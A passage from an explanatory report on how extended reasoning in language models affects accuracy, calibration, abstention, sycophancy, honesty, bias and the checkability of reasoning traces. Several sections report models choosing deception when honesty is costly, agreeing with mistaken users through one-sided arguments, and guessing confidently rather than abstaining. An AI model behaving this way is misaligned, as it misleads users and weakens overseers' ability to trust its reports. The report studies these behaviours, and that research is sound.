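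In the simplest task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no thinking. As its traces got longer, its accuracy fell to about 85–90%, both with set budgets and in the ranking. When the irrelevant material was Python code, accuracy fell to about 80% with a larger budget. In the traces, the model tries to use everything in the prompt, considers the simple answer, and then goes back to the distractions.

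With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 70% for the shortest of the five responses and 30% for the longest, but there was no such decline when the researchers set the budget. Confusion that causes both long traces and wrong answers would produce this pattern. The decline in Claude Opus 4 under set budgets is much better evidence that the extra thinking itself did harm. The effect also depends on the model, since OpenAI's o3 got better at the Python version with a larger budget.

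Familiar wording caused a similar failure. In one problem, a room of n people has a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are, which is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often tried to solve the birthday paradox instead, and both did worse with larger reasoning budgets.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. As Claude Opus 4's thinking budget grew, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little, and its errors grew. Showing the model 8 or 16 example students with their grades largely fixed this.

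The researchers also used zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives where or does which job. Accuracy declined more with longer reasoning when they ranked five attempts at each puzzle by length than when they set thinking budgets. Under set budgets, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 rose, fell and rose again. Gema and colleagues suggest that models manage their thinking worse without a set limit. A simpler explanation is that the longest attempt tends to be the one in which the model ran into a contradiction. The longest traces fit this explanation, since they were full of second-guessing and trial hypotheses.

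On standard arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K, these models stayed accurate however long they thought. The study therefore shows that longer thinking can cause errors in models from 2025, but it does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Cutting one trace at many points

Truncation comes closest to showing how a particular stretch of thinking affected the answer. Guan and colleagues call their version step-wise truncation probing. The model first writes a complete trace, which the researchers split at blank lines, merging short neighboring blocks into steps that average about 256 tokens. At each boundary, they keep the text so far, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and have the model generate 16 answers from that same reasoning.

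For a trace of n steps, L(k) is the number of thinking tokens in the first k steps, and P(k) is the share of the 16 answers that are right when the model answers after step k. The starting point, k = 0, involves no thinking, and k = n is the complete trace. The earliest best stopping point, k*, is the first boundary at which P(k) reaches its highest value. There are two measures of overthinking:

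- The overthinking ratio, OR = 1 − L(k*)/L(n), is the fraction of thinking tokens that come after the best stopping point.
- The accuracy degradation, AD = P(k*) − P(n), is the accuracy lost between that point and the end.

Take an invented trace of 8,000 tokens, with answers at four points:

| Thinking tokens kept | Right answers out of 16 | P(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 75% |
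| 4,000 | 12 | 75% |
| 8,000 | 10 | 62.5% |

The trace first reaches its highest accuracy, 75%, at 2,000 tokens. So OR is 1 − 2,000/8,000 = 75%, and AD is 75% − 62.5% = 12.5 percentage points.

Each later cut gives the model more of the same trace and changes nothing else, so neither the difficulty of the question nor differences between attempts can explain a change in accuracy along the trace. The method is artificial in that it makes the model answer at points where it would have kept thinking. This made little difference, at least at the starting point, where accuracy averaged 36.3% when the researchers cut off all thinking and 37.4% when they used a separate prompt that asked for an answer without reasoning.

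Guan and colleagues applied the method to 963 questions, with 16 traces per question from each of the six models. The models were gpt-oss-20b, two Qwen3 models and three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The questions came from AIME, MATH500, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table gives averages over the models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with full thinking | Thinking tokens | OR | AD (points) |
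|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 13.1% | 67.2% | 13,121 | 57.2% | 4.9 |
| MATH500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 3,678 | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.0% | 63.2% | 5,668 | 61.4% | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.8% | 62.1% | 10,659 | 59.9% | 12.4 |
| Average | 36.3% | 71.8% | 8,281 | 64.3% | 9.0 |

On average, 64.3% of the thinking came after the best stopping point, and accuracy fell 9.03 points between that point and the end. Across models, that share ranged from 41.1% for gpt-oss-20b to 74.4% for the larger Qwen3 model, and the drop in accuracy ranged from 5.6 to 13.4 points.

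A large share of surplus thinking (OR) doesn't imply a large loss of accuracy (AD). On MATH500, nearly four-fifths of the models' thinking was surplus, but it lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. On GPQA Diamond, a smaller share was surplus, but accuracy fell by 17 points. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, OR and AD had a weak negative correlation of −0.33.

Most steps late in a trace left accuracy unchanged. Of the steps that did change it, a larger share lowered it than earlier in the trace. This agrees with the survey by Hu and colleagues, which reports that models mostly use self-reflection to confirm an answer they already have, and rarely change it.

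OR overstates surplus thinking because it includes failed attempts at hard problems, which aren't unnecessary in the usual sense. If a model never gives a right answer in a trace, P(k) is zero throughout, so the first boundary to reach the maximum is the starting point. The trace then gets an OR of 100%, the same as a trace on a question that the model could have answered immediately.

### How much of the loss is chance?

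Both measures depend on the highest of many noisy measurements, which tends to be too high. In the invented trace, the difference between 12 and 10 right answers out of 16 could easily be luck. If one of the 12 answers at 2,000 tokens had been wrong, the best stopping point would have moved to 4,000 tokens and OR would have dropped from 75% to 50%.

The problem gets worse with more cuts. An 8,000-token trace has about 33 points to measure. Suppose the model's real chance of a right answer is 50% at every one of them, so that thinking neither helps nor hurts. The best of the 33 measurements would still average about 12 right answers out of 16. The method would give an AD of about 25 points and an OR of more than 50%, even though the trace has no overthinking.

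Real traces are mostly less noisy than that, because chance has little effect on accuracy when a model is almost always right or almost always wrong. This is probably part of why the benchmarks differ. The models usually get every answer right on MATH500, but on GPQA Diamond their answers often vary among four options, and even a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

In an appendix, Guan and colleagues discarded some of the 16 answers at each cut to check how the figures change with the number of answers.

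| Answers per cut | OR | AD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 11.1 |
| 8 | 69.1% | 9.9 |
| 12 | 66.2% | 9.3 |
| 16 | 64.3% | 9.0 |

Both figures are still falling at 16 answers, so both are too high. The paper's confidence intervals, such as 8.4–9.7 points for AD, don't account for this because they were calculated as if the measured curves were exact. Guan and colleagues say that 16 answers may not be enough to find the true optimum, but they don't estimate how much too high the figures are. Noise of this kind usually shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, which allows a rough estimate. That rule fits all four AD figures closely, and extending it to an unlimited number of answers gives an AD of about 7 points. It fits the OR figures less well, and the estimate there is a little over 50%.

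Another result in the paper points to a smaller but real loss. The researchers chose one token limit for all 16 traces on a question, instead of the best stopping point for each trace. Each measurement then averages 256 answers, which reduces the effect of luck considerably. The best shared limits gave an accuracy of about 76%, compared with 72.3% for full thinking on the same measure and 81% with a separate stopping point for each trace. The gain of about 4 points is less than half of the headline AD. The difference between the two gains is partly noise and probably partly real variation between traces.

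Even a perfectly measured AD would not show how much accuracy a model could gain by stopping earlier. A model that wavers between two options will favor the right one at some point, perhaps for no good reason, but only someone with the answer key can tell when to stop it.

### Wasteful and harmful overthinking

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things that can happen when a model keeps thinking after reaching the right answer. In verbose overthinking, the model keeps the answer and only wastes tokens. In harmful overthinking, it ends with a wrong answer. They split each reasoning trace into steps at line breaks and forced an answer after every step by adding the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". A trace counts as harmful if at least one of these answers is right and the final one is wrong.

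By this count, harmful overthinking is common. It occurred in 22% of GPQA responses from a Qwen3 model and 20% of those from InternS1, another open-weight model. On 2025 AIME problems, the rate was 33% for both. If the Qwen3 model had always stopped at its first right answer, its AIME accuracy would have been 91.7% instead of 58.3%.

These rates are far higher than the AD of about 5 points that Guan and colleagues found on AIME. The two studies used different models and different standards. Caldarella and colleagues count a single right answer anywhere in the trace, and the Qwen3 model's AIME traces averaged 372 steps. If a model had a 1% chance of being right at each of 372 independent cuts, it would be right at least once 98% of the time. Neighboring cuts aren't independent, so the real effect of luck is smaller, but this method can still count a model as having had the right answer when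 it only hit on it once by chance.

Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck as the main explanation. Guessing should succeed more often on multiple-choice questions, so if early right answers were mostly guesses, harmful overthinking should be more common there. It was less common in their main experiments, which used questions about images. Among questions that a model got right at some point, harmful overthinking occurred on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-answer questions. Guessing alone is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, although the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty and in how long the models' reasoning traces are.

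A judge model classified the causes of error in 4,842 harmful traces on image questions. Usually the model had misread the image on a second look or changed its conclusion without a good reason. Arithmetic slips were not the most common cause for any model on any benchmark. One model, when asked what would happen to a food web if the gulls disappeared, correctly answered that krill would decrease. It then switched its answer to herring, although its own explanation said that herring would increase.

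Extra thinking can turn wrong answers right as well as right answers wrong, so measuring its effect on accuracy requires counting both. Zhou and colleagues do this each time the token budget increases, calling a change from wrong to right a positive flip and a change from right to wrong a negative flip. Accuracy falls only when negative flips outnumber positive ones, and the difference between the two must equal the change in the number of problems solved. These definitions are useful, but the paper's counts can't be correct as described, because they show many more negative than positive flips between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens while the reported accuracy is slightly higher at 16,000.

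Stopping the model sooner reduces wasted steps, but it can increase harm. Caldarella and colleagues stopped the model once its forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. When they required five unchanged steps, the average trace shrank from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Stopping early can cut off a trace that has lost the right answer but would have recovered it.

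Guan and colleagues calculate that, with perfect hindsight, a model stopped at the ideal point in each trace could match the accuracy of full thinking with 14% of the usual tokens. It would need 35% with one ideal limit per question, and 71% if the only choice for each question were between full thinking and none. The researchers adapted a published method for each of these three approaches, and all three fell short of the hindsight results. One difficulty is that the ideal length varies even between attempts at the same question. When the same model answered a question twice, the overthinking ratios of the two traces differed by 20 percentage points on average.

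## What does extra thinking change besides accuracy?

Thinking can change a model's behavior even when it doesn't change how many questions the model gets right. It may bring the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, make the model more or less likely to say "I don't know", or make it less likely to agree with a user who is wrong. To measure these effects, researchers need to run the same model with thinking on and off, or at several thinking budgets, and change nothing else.

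Much of the published evidence compares different models, which doesn't isolate the effect of extra thinking. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran two OpenAI models at maximum effort on a test of factual knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers to 92% of the questions it didn't get fully right, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The models declined to answer the rest or got them partly right. The effort setting can't explain this gap because it was the same for both models. Comparing a reasoning model with the ordinary model its developers started from is better but still imperfect, because the extra training can change how the model answers as well as how long it thinks.

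### Stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only two confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 60 | 75% | 20 points |
| 65% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 25 points |

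The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Here it is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 25 = 21 points, or 0.21. A model that gets 68 of the 100 answers right could reach an ECE of zero by giving 68% confidence every time, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Giving every answer 68% confidence results in an AUROC of 0.5, and the model in the table gets about 0.63.

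*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Most of these pairs differ in training, but Qwen3-32B can run with thinking on or off, so comparing its two modes isolates the effect of thinking. The paper's main tables list identical figures for Qwen3 with thinking and for QwQ, a different model, which is probably a copying error. The figures below come instead from two further runs on factual questions, in which the models stated their confidence either as a phrase such as "highly likely" or as a number.

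| Questions and format | ECE, thinking off → on | AUROC, off → on | Accuracy, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, phrase | 0.169 → 0.079 | 0.673 → 0.778 | 71.7% → 74.2% |
| TriviaQA, number | 0.238 → 0.169 | 0.739 → 0.808 | 70.7% → 74.2% |
| NonambigQA, phrase | 0.370 → 0.246 | 0.600 → 0.710 | 51.0% → 51.6% |
| NonambigQA, number | 0.379 → 0.380 | 0.659 → 0.725 | 50.9% → 51.7% |

Thinking made Qwen3 better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones in all four runs, and it reduced calibration error in three. Accuracy hardly changed on NonambigQA, so better knowledge can't explain the improvement there. Even with thinking, the model remained very overconfident on these harder questions.

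Yoon and colleagues think the improvement comes from considering alternatives. They asked another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, who set up the Athenian council of 500, and truncated its trace at different points to track its answer and confidence. It always gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, but its confidence dropped when it brought up Pericles and recovered once it had ruled him out. Across many questions, calibration improved steadily along the traces of reasoning models, but not along those of ordinary models.

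They also edited this model's traces and had it state its confidence again. With the original traces, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.042. Removing the model's assessment of its own confidence raised the ECE only to 0.063, while removing hedges such as "maybe" raised it to 0.109. Removing the alternatives and the backtracking, which left only the argument for the final answer, raised it to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). A trace containing only the argument for one answer apparently leaves the model about as overconfident as having no trace.

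Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of this exploratory style. GLM-4's expected calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and two other models made smaller gains. Each comparison uses the same model with and without the examples, but the examples may also have taught it to hedge. Adding "Wait" to make reasoning models continue brought no reliable further gain.

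Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that longer reasoning can cause overconfidence. They suggest that a model commits to a hypothesis in its first few tokens and then writes text that supports it, which raises the model's confidence but not its accuracy. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model without reasoning training, 47 trick questions and prompted it to reason at four lengths, up to about 2,000 tokens.

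Their figures don't support the claim well. The calibration error fell from 0.104 at the shortest of the three reasoning lengths to 0.050 at the next and 0.015 at the longest, so calibration improved. They also report that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every length. That is impossible with a calibration error of 0.015, because the average gap across confidence levels can't be smaller than the overall gap. The model, the questions and the kind of reasoning all differ from those of Yoon and colleagues, which might explain conflicting results, but these figures don't establish much of a conflict.

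### Saying "I don't know"

Some questions have no good answer. If a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give the dog, the right response is to ask what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how often models abstain on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises and math problems with necessary details deleted. Models could abstain by saying "I don't know", pointing out the problem or asking for the missing information.

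Reasoning models were much worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they were built from. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, compared with 46% for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Qwen 2.5 32B abstained on 71%, compared with 43% for s1.1, a reasoning model built from it. The average drop was 24 points, but that includes the effects of training as well as extra thinking.

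To isolate the effect of thinking, Kirichenko and colleagues ran the same model with its reasoning cut off at different budgets, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As s1.1's budget grew, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, while its abstention stayed flat on one set of math problems and fell on another. The DeepSeek-trained model also abstained less with larger budgets on science and harder math questions. On easier math it often finished within 512 tokens, so larger budgets made little difference. OpenAI's o1, by contrast, abstained best at its default effort setting. These same-model comparisons therefore support a decline in abstention only for the two open-weight models, and that decline is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

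The proposed cause is reinforcement learning on problems that all have a checkable answer, where a confident guess sometimes earns a reward but declining to answer never does. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open-weight model, and found that overall abstention fell only slightly after this stage of training, from 53% to 51% in the smaller model and from 67% to 66% in the larger one.

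The traces often contained doubts that the final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This may explain how thinking can improve calibration and still reduce abstention. Yoon and colleagues required a confidence level with every answer, so the model had to report doubts that it could omit if it only had to answer the question.

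When a question has an answer that the model may not know, the effect of extra thinking varies by model. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested 14 models at several levels of thinking, and told most of them to answer only when sure. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of all questions that GPT-5 answered wrongly rose by 9 points between low and high effort. It rose by 12 points for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

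These changes came mostly from the models attempting more or fewer questions. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at lower effort. For Grok-3 mini, 93% of the wrong answers that were eliminated became abstentions, not right answers. More thinking seems to make some models more willing to answer and others less willing.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng attribute the rise in wrong answers to confirmation bias. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b guesses that a researcher received an honor "maybe in 2005", invents supporting details, and ends up fairly sure of the wrong year. Their statistical evidence for this mechanism is weaker than this example. The wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort, which they took as a sign that the model commits earlier at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times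 as long on average, so 17% of the way through would usually be later in tokens.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) found a similar shift in a frontier model when it tested how many facts models could produce about 500 entities. As the effort setting of Claude Opus 4.6 went from low to high, the facts it listed per entity rose from 11 to 23, and the number of entities for which it listed nothing fell from 90 to 15. It recalled more of the known facts (30.6%, up from 17.2%), but a smaller share of its statements were correct (54.2%, down from 70.8%). GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed on a score that combines these two measures, but their recall could still have risen while their precision fell.

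For newer models, the best public source is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions. Its prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. A separate "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right.

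On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Opus 5 has an accuracy of 60% and a score of 35 at extra-high effort. So it must have answered 25% of the questions wrongly, out of the 40% it didn't get right, which is a hallucination rate of about 62%. At maximum effort, its accuracy is 61% and its score is 37, and the rate is again about 62%. Artificial Analysis also reports nearly equal scores for GPT-6 Astra at two settings, 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. Extra thinking near the top of the range doesn't seem to change how readily these models guess. The comparison doesn't cover low effort, where Claude Opus 4.6 behaved most differently.

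### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. Thinking could reduce it by letting the model work out the answer for itself, or it could just produce better arguments for the user's view. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning generally made the final decision less sycophantic across a range of models. In some cases, though, the model still agreed with the user and justified this with one-sided arguments or faulty calculations. Models were more sycophantic on subjective questions and when the user's view came with a claim of authority.

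The team also examined the internal states of three open-weight models and found that the tendency to agree with the user changed during the reasoning, after the models had read the prompt. This would explain why thinking can either correct or reinforce the user's mistake.

The benefit was much smaller in a comparison between models. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), misleading pressure from users lowered the accuracy of all six models tested. OpenAI's o3 lost 7 points, while GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, lost 3.5. DeepSeek-R1 lost 6 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek V3, lost 7. Reasoning models gave in to the user in 17.3% of cases and the others in 21.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results do not contradict the finding of Feng, Chen and colleagues, because the models differ in training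 as well as in thinking. A reasoning model may be less sycophantic than it would be without its trace, yet no less sycophantic than a different model.

Trace length doesn't predict sycophancy well either. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five reasoning models on questions about images and found only weak correlations between length and sycophantic answers, positive for some models and negative for others. Such correlations can't show what a larger thinking budget would do. A more informative experiment replaced the reasoning a model wrote under pressure with the reasoning it had written without pressure. On a task that required a lot of reasoning, this restored most of the answers the pressure had changed. Thinking therefore offers little protection if the user's opinion has already shaped the trace.

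### Honesty and social bias

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) gave models choices in which honesty put them at a disadvantage, and either forced an immediate answer or required them to reason first. When answering immediately, models favored the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often as the disadvantage grew. When they reasoned first, they chose honesty significantly more often in every model family tested, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

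The traces only partly support the idea that the models choose honesty because of the arguments they write out. The researchers gave traces from Gemma 27B to another model, Gemini 3 Flash, and asked it to predict whether Gemma would choose honesty or deception. Gemini was right for about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception. It therefore predicted an honest choice for nearly half of the traces that ended in deception. Something other than the visible argument seems to affect the choice, at least in those cases.

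Reasoning before answering can increase social bias. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested models with an instruction to reason and then with that instruction replaced by "My answer would be:" to get a direct response. Models that reasoned first showed substantially larger preferences between social groups when the question compared the groups directly. Reasoning mostly made no significant difference when models judged each group in a separate prompt, except on one set of questions, where most models showed a gap, though a much smaller one than in direct comparisons. Reasoning also made the results more consistent across different wordings of the prompt.

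One possible reason is that a direct comparison leads the model to write arguments for preferring one group, and the answer then follows them. But Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found only a moderate correlation, mostly below 0.6, between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer. At 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for only about a third of the variation in bias in the answer.

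### Which effects recur

The best-supported effect is that extra thinking changes how often a model attempts an answer. This appeared in several of the 14 models that Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested and in Claude Opus 4.6. More thinking usually led to more attempts and more wrong answers, but not in every model, so a user can't assume which way a new model will change.

The evidence that extra thinking improves calibration comes from one study, though it includes same-model comparisons in four models, counting the three that were given examples of exploratory reasoning. All four had about 32 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier. The evidence that models abstain less on unanswerable questions also comes from one study, and only two of its models showed this decline when nothing but the thinking budget changed. The effects on honesty and on direct comparisons between social groups each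 appeared in several models, but in only one study. Thinking probably reduces sycophancy, but the reduction varies across questions and is too small to make reasoning models clearly more resistant than others.

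## Can a careful reader tell from the reasoning whether it is sound?

Someone reading a trace can try to predict whether its answer is right, or can check the argument for the first false step. A hard question or a hesitant tone may be enough to suggest that the answer is wrong, even to a reader who hasn't followed the argument. Finding the first false step requires following the argument, and even experts and the best models often disagree about where that step is.

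Researchers use "verification" for two different tasks. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) defines verifying a trace as deciding whether its final answer is correct. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) requires a verifier to check every step and, if any are wrong, give the number of the first incorrect one. A judge model can be good at predicting which answers are right but bad at finding errors, so a high verification score means little unless the reader knows which task was tested.

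### Predicting whether the answer is right

The question alone often helps a reader predict whether a model's answer is wrong. If a model usually fails at graduate-level physics, a reader can predict many of its wrong answers without reading the trace. To measure what the trace adds, researchers have to compare predictions made with and without it. Algaba, Carlon and colleagues made this comparison in *How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* (2026), using a design they call an observability ladder. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the added value of summaries and traces in the ladder study depended heavily on how capable the reader was and whether it could see the prompt. So there is no single figure for how much a trace reveals. A capable reader that sees the question may be able to work out the answer itself, which leaves less for the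 trace to add.

In a related experiment, *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) measured how another model's reasoning changes a reader's answers. The readers were models that answered benchmark questions first from the question alone and then with part of a reasoning trace. One reader, called Jev, got 66.7% right from the question alone. With the first tenth of the trace, it changed 6.2% of its answers from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong, a net gain of only 2.5 points. The gain could be much larger later in the trace, reaching 10.9 points at the end on GPQA Diamond. Since a trace usually states its answer near the end, some of that gain may come from copying the answer rather than following the argument.

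Summaries could be worse evidence than traces. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that summarizing may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which a reader would need to judge how confident the model was, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. The paper does not test this on summaries.

The features that look most like careful thought are not the best predictors of a right answer. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label behaviors in 15,282 responses from 15 small open-weight models, some of which also take images. The table shows, for text-only models, the accuracy of responses with each behavior minus the accuracy of responses without it. The last column compares attempts at the same problem, using a separate test in which Qwen3-4B,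 a small reasoning model, answered each of 250 math problems eight times.

| Behavior | All text-only responses | Same problem, Qwen3-4B thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 points | +30.5 points |
| Corrects itself | +12.4 points | +26.7 points |
| Considers alternatives | +1.0 points | +4.8 points |
| Expresses uncertainty | −13.9 points | +0.6 points |

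Reasoning models corrected themselves, considered alternatives and expressed uncertainty far more often than ordinary models did, but their confidence matched their reasoning only about as often as ordinary models' did. Expressions of uncertainty seem to go with wrong answers mainly because both are more common on hard problems. This link nearly disappears when answers to the same problem are compared, which holds difficulty constant.

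Self-correction is harder to interpret, because it is a sign both that something went wrong and that the model found it. Among responses with at least one detected failure, those with self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often. A correction is therefore a good sign when it follows a mistake the reader has already spotted, but a weaker one when the trace has no visible mistake.

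The 79.6-point gap for well-matched confidence is suspiciously large. Responses with this label were right 99.6% of the time, and the rest only 20.0%. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it assigned the labels, so it was likely to label a confident argument for a wrong answer overconfident. In that case, the label partly restates whether the answer is right. Nyandwi and colleagues have some evidence against this. GPT-4o labeled confidence as well matched in 95.9% of text responses with sound reasoning but only 3.4% of lucky guesses, which are also right answers. But GPT-4o also decided which responses were lucky guesses. A user without an answer key couldn't apply the label in the same way, so it would predict correctness less well in practice.

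Other predictors don't depend on anyone reading the argument. Length is one, as Dinardi and colleagues showed by choosing the shortest of five responses. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, measured how close each stage of a trace was to each option of a multiple-choice question, to see whether the model moved steadily toward one option or wavered. A verifier built from these features helped to pick better answers. *Tracing the Traces* found that the size and direction of changes in the network's internal states during reasoning predicted accuracy better than standard confidence measures based on the output. Choosing answers this way used up to 70% fewer tokens than majority voting. These methods can help in deciding which answer to trust, but they can't identify what is wrong with an argument.

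### Finding the first false step

To find out whether a judge can check an argument, researchers need to know where the errors are. They divide the argument into numbered steps, and experts mark the first one that is false. Later steps are hard to label, because a step can follow correctly from a false one.

Marking the first false step also avoids having to decide which error caused the wrong answer. In an example that Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators, a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution uses 2R, and the later steps consistently keep that value. Step 7 then contains a separate mistake that causes the wrong final answer, but the annotators should still mark step 2. A judge can therefore find the first false step without showing that the answer depended on it, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) treats the importance of steps as a separate thing to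 measure.

A process reward model is a model trained on labels of this kind to score each step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) defines the score as the probability that a step is correct, given that all the steps before it are. The training examples therefore end at the first false step, since the condition no longer holds after that. Multiplying the scores gives the estimated probability that the whole trace is correct:

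V(trace) = V(step 1) × V(step 2 | step 1) × … × V(step T | steps 1 to T − 1)

If a trace has nine steps that each score 0.98, the product is about 0.83. If one of those steps scores 0.40 instead, the product falls to 0.34. Length also lowers the product. A trace with 50 steps that each score 0.98 gets only 0.36, about the same as the short trace with a step that is probably wrong. Small errors in the scores therefore compound over a long trace.

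The meaning of a score depends on where the labels came from. For PRM800K, a large public set, people judged the steps of solutions to competition-style math problems. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) note in *GRACE* that this is expensive, so later projects such as Math-Shepherd produced labels automatically from final answers. The model continues from a step several times, and the step gets a good label if the continuations often reach the right answer. Such a label measures whether the model can still succeed from that point, so a false step that the model usually repairs gets a good label, and so does an irrelevant one.

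Even a perfect step checker would not catch every flaw in an argument. *Verify to Amplify* states that its definition doesn't require a trace to make progress toward the answer, so a list of true but irrelevant statements would pass.

On difficult material, general-purpose models now find errors better than process reward models do. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Hard2Verify, which contains 200 solutions to advanced competition problems in which people labeled every step. It scored the models by balanced F1, which is high only if a model both catches the false steps and accepts the correct ones.

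| Judge | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 69.4 |
| Strongest process reward models | 35–60 |

The range for process reward models comes from the benchmark's original evaluation, which used a different prompt, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is wide. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step as false (82% of the time), but it caught only 62.5% of the false steps.

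A judge found that one solution falsely claimed that all roots of a certain polynomial, apart from 1, have absolute value below 1. For k = 2, the polynomial is r² + r − 2 = (r − 1)(r + 2), which has the root −2. The solution had ruled out other roots with absolute value exactly 1 but overlooked the larger ones. The judge called the error fatal because the rest of the argument depended on this claim. A reader could easily miss the error, since the false claim reads like a true one and comes with a supporting argument. The quickest way to catch it is to try a small case, such as k = 2.

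Wang and colleagues also combined several judges into a jury. Each juror lists defects independently, then either another model merges the lists or the jurors debate them, with a moderator that can't see the problem or the solution. A jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b beat Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, at 8–16% of the cost of Opus. It would still score slightly below GPT-5.4 alone. The scores only measure whether the judges picked the right steps, so a judge could get credit for flagging a false step even if its reason was wrong.

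### Does knowing the answer help a judge check the argument?

Researchers often give judges the benchmark's answer key. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether having the key makes judges better at checking reasoning or only lets them compare the conclusion with the key.

The physics questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Each had to be well-posed, require several steps of reasoning and have a single exact answer. Of the 99 questions reviewed closely, 16 had an official answer that was wrong or physically defective. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to each of the final 79 questions, for a total of 237 solutions.

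The judges read numbered solutions, not raw reasoning traces. The prompt told the models to show a complete solution with one logical operation per step. Like the worked solution to the train problem, these solutions were written for a reader, and the judges could not see any hidden reasoning that came before them. A raw trace, with its false starts, would probably be harder to check, because exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement when the researchers piloted their labels.

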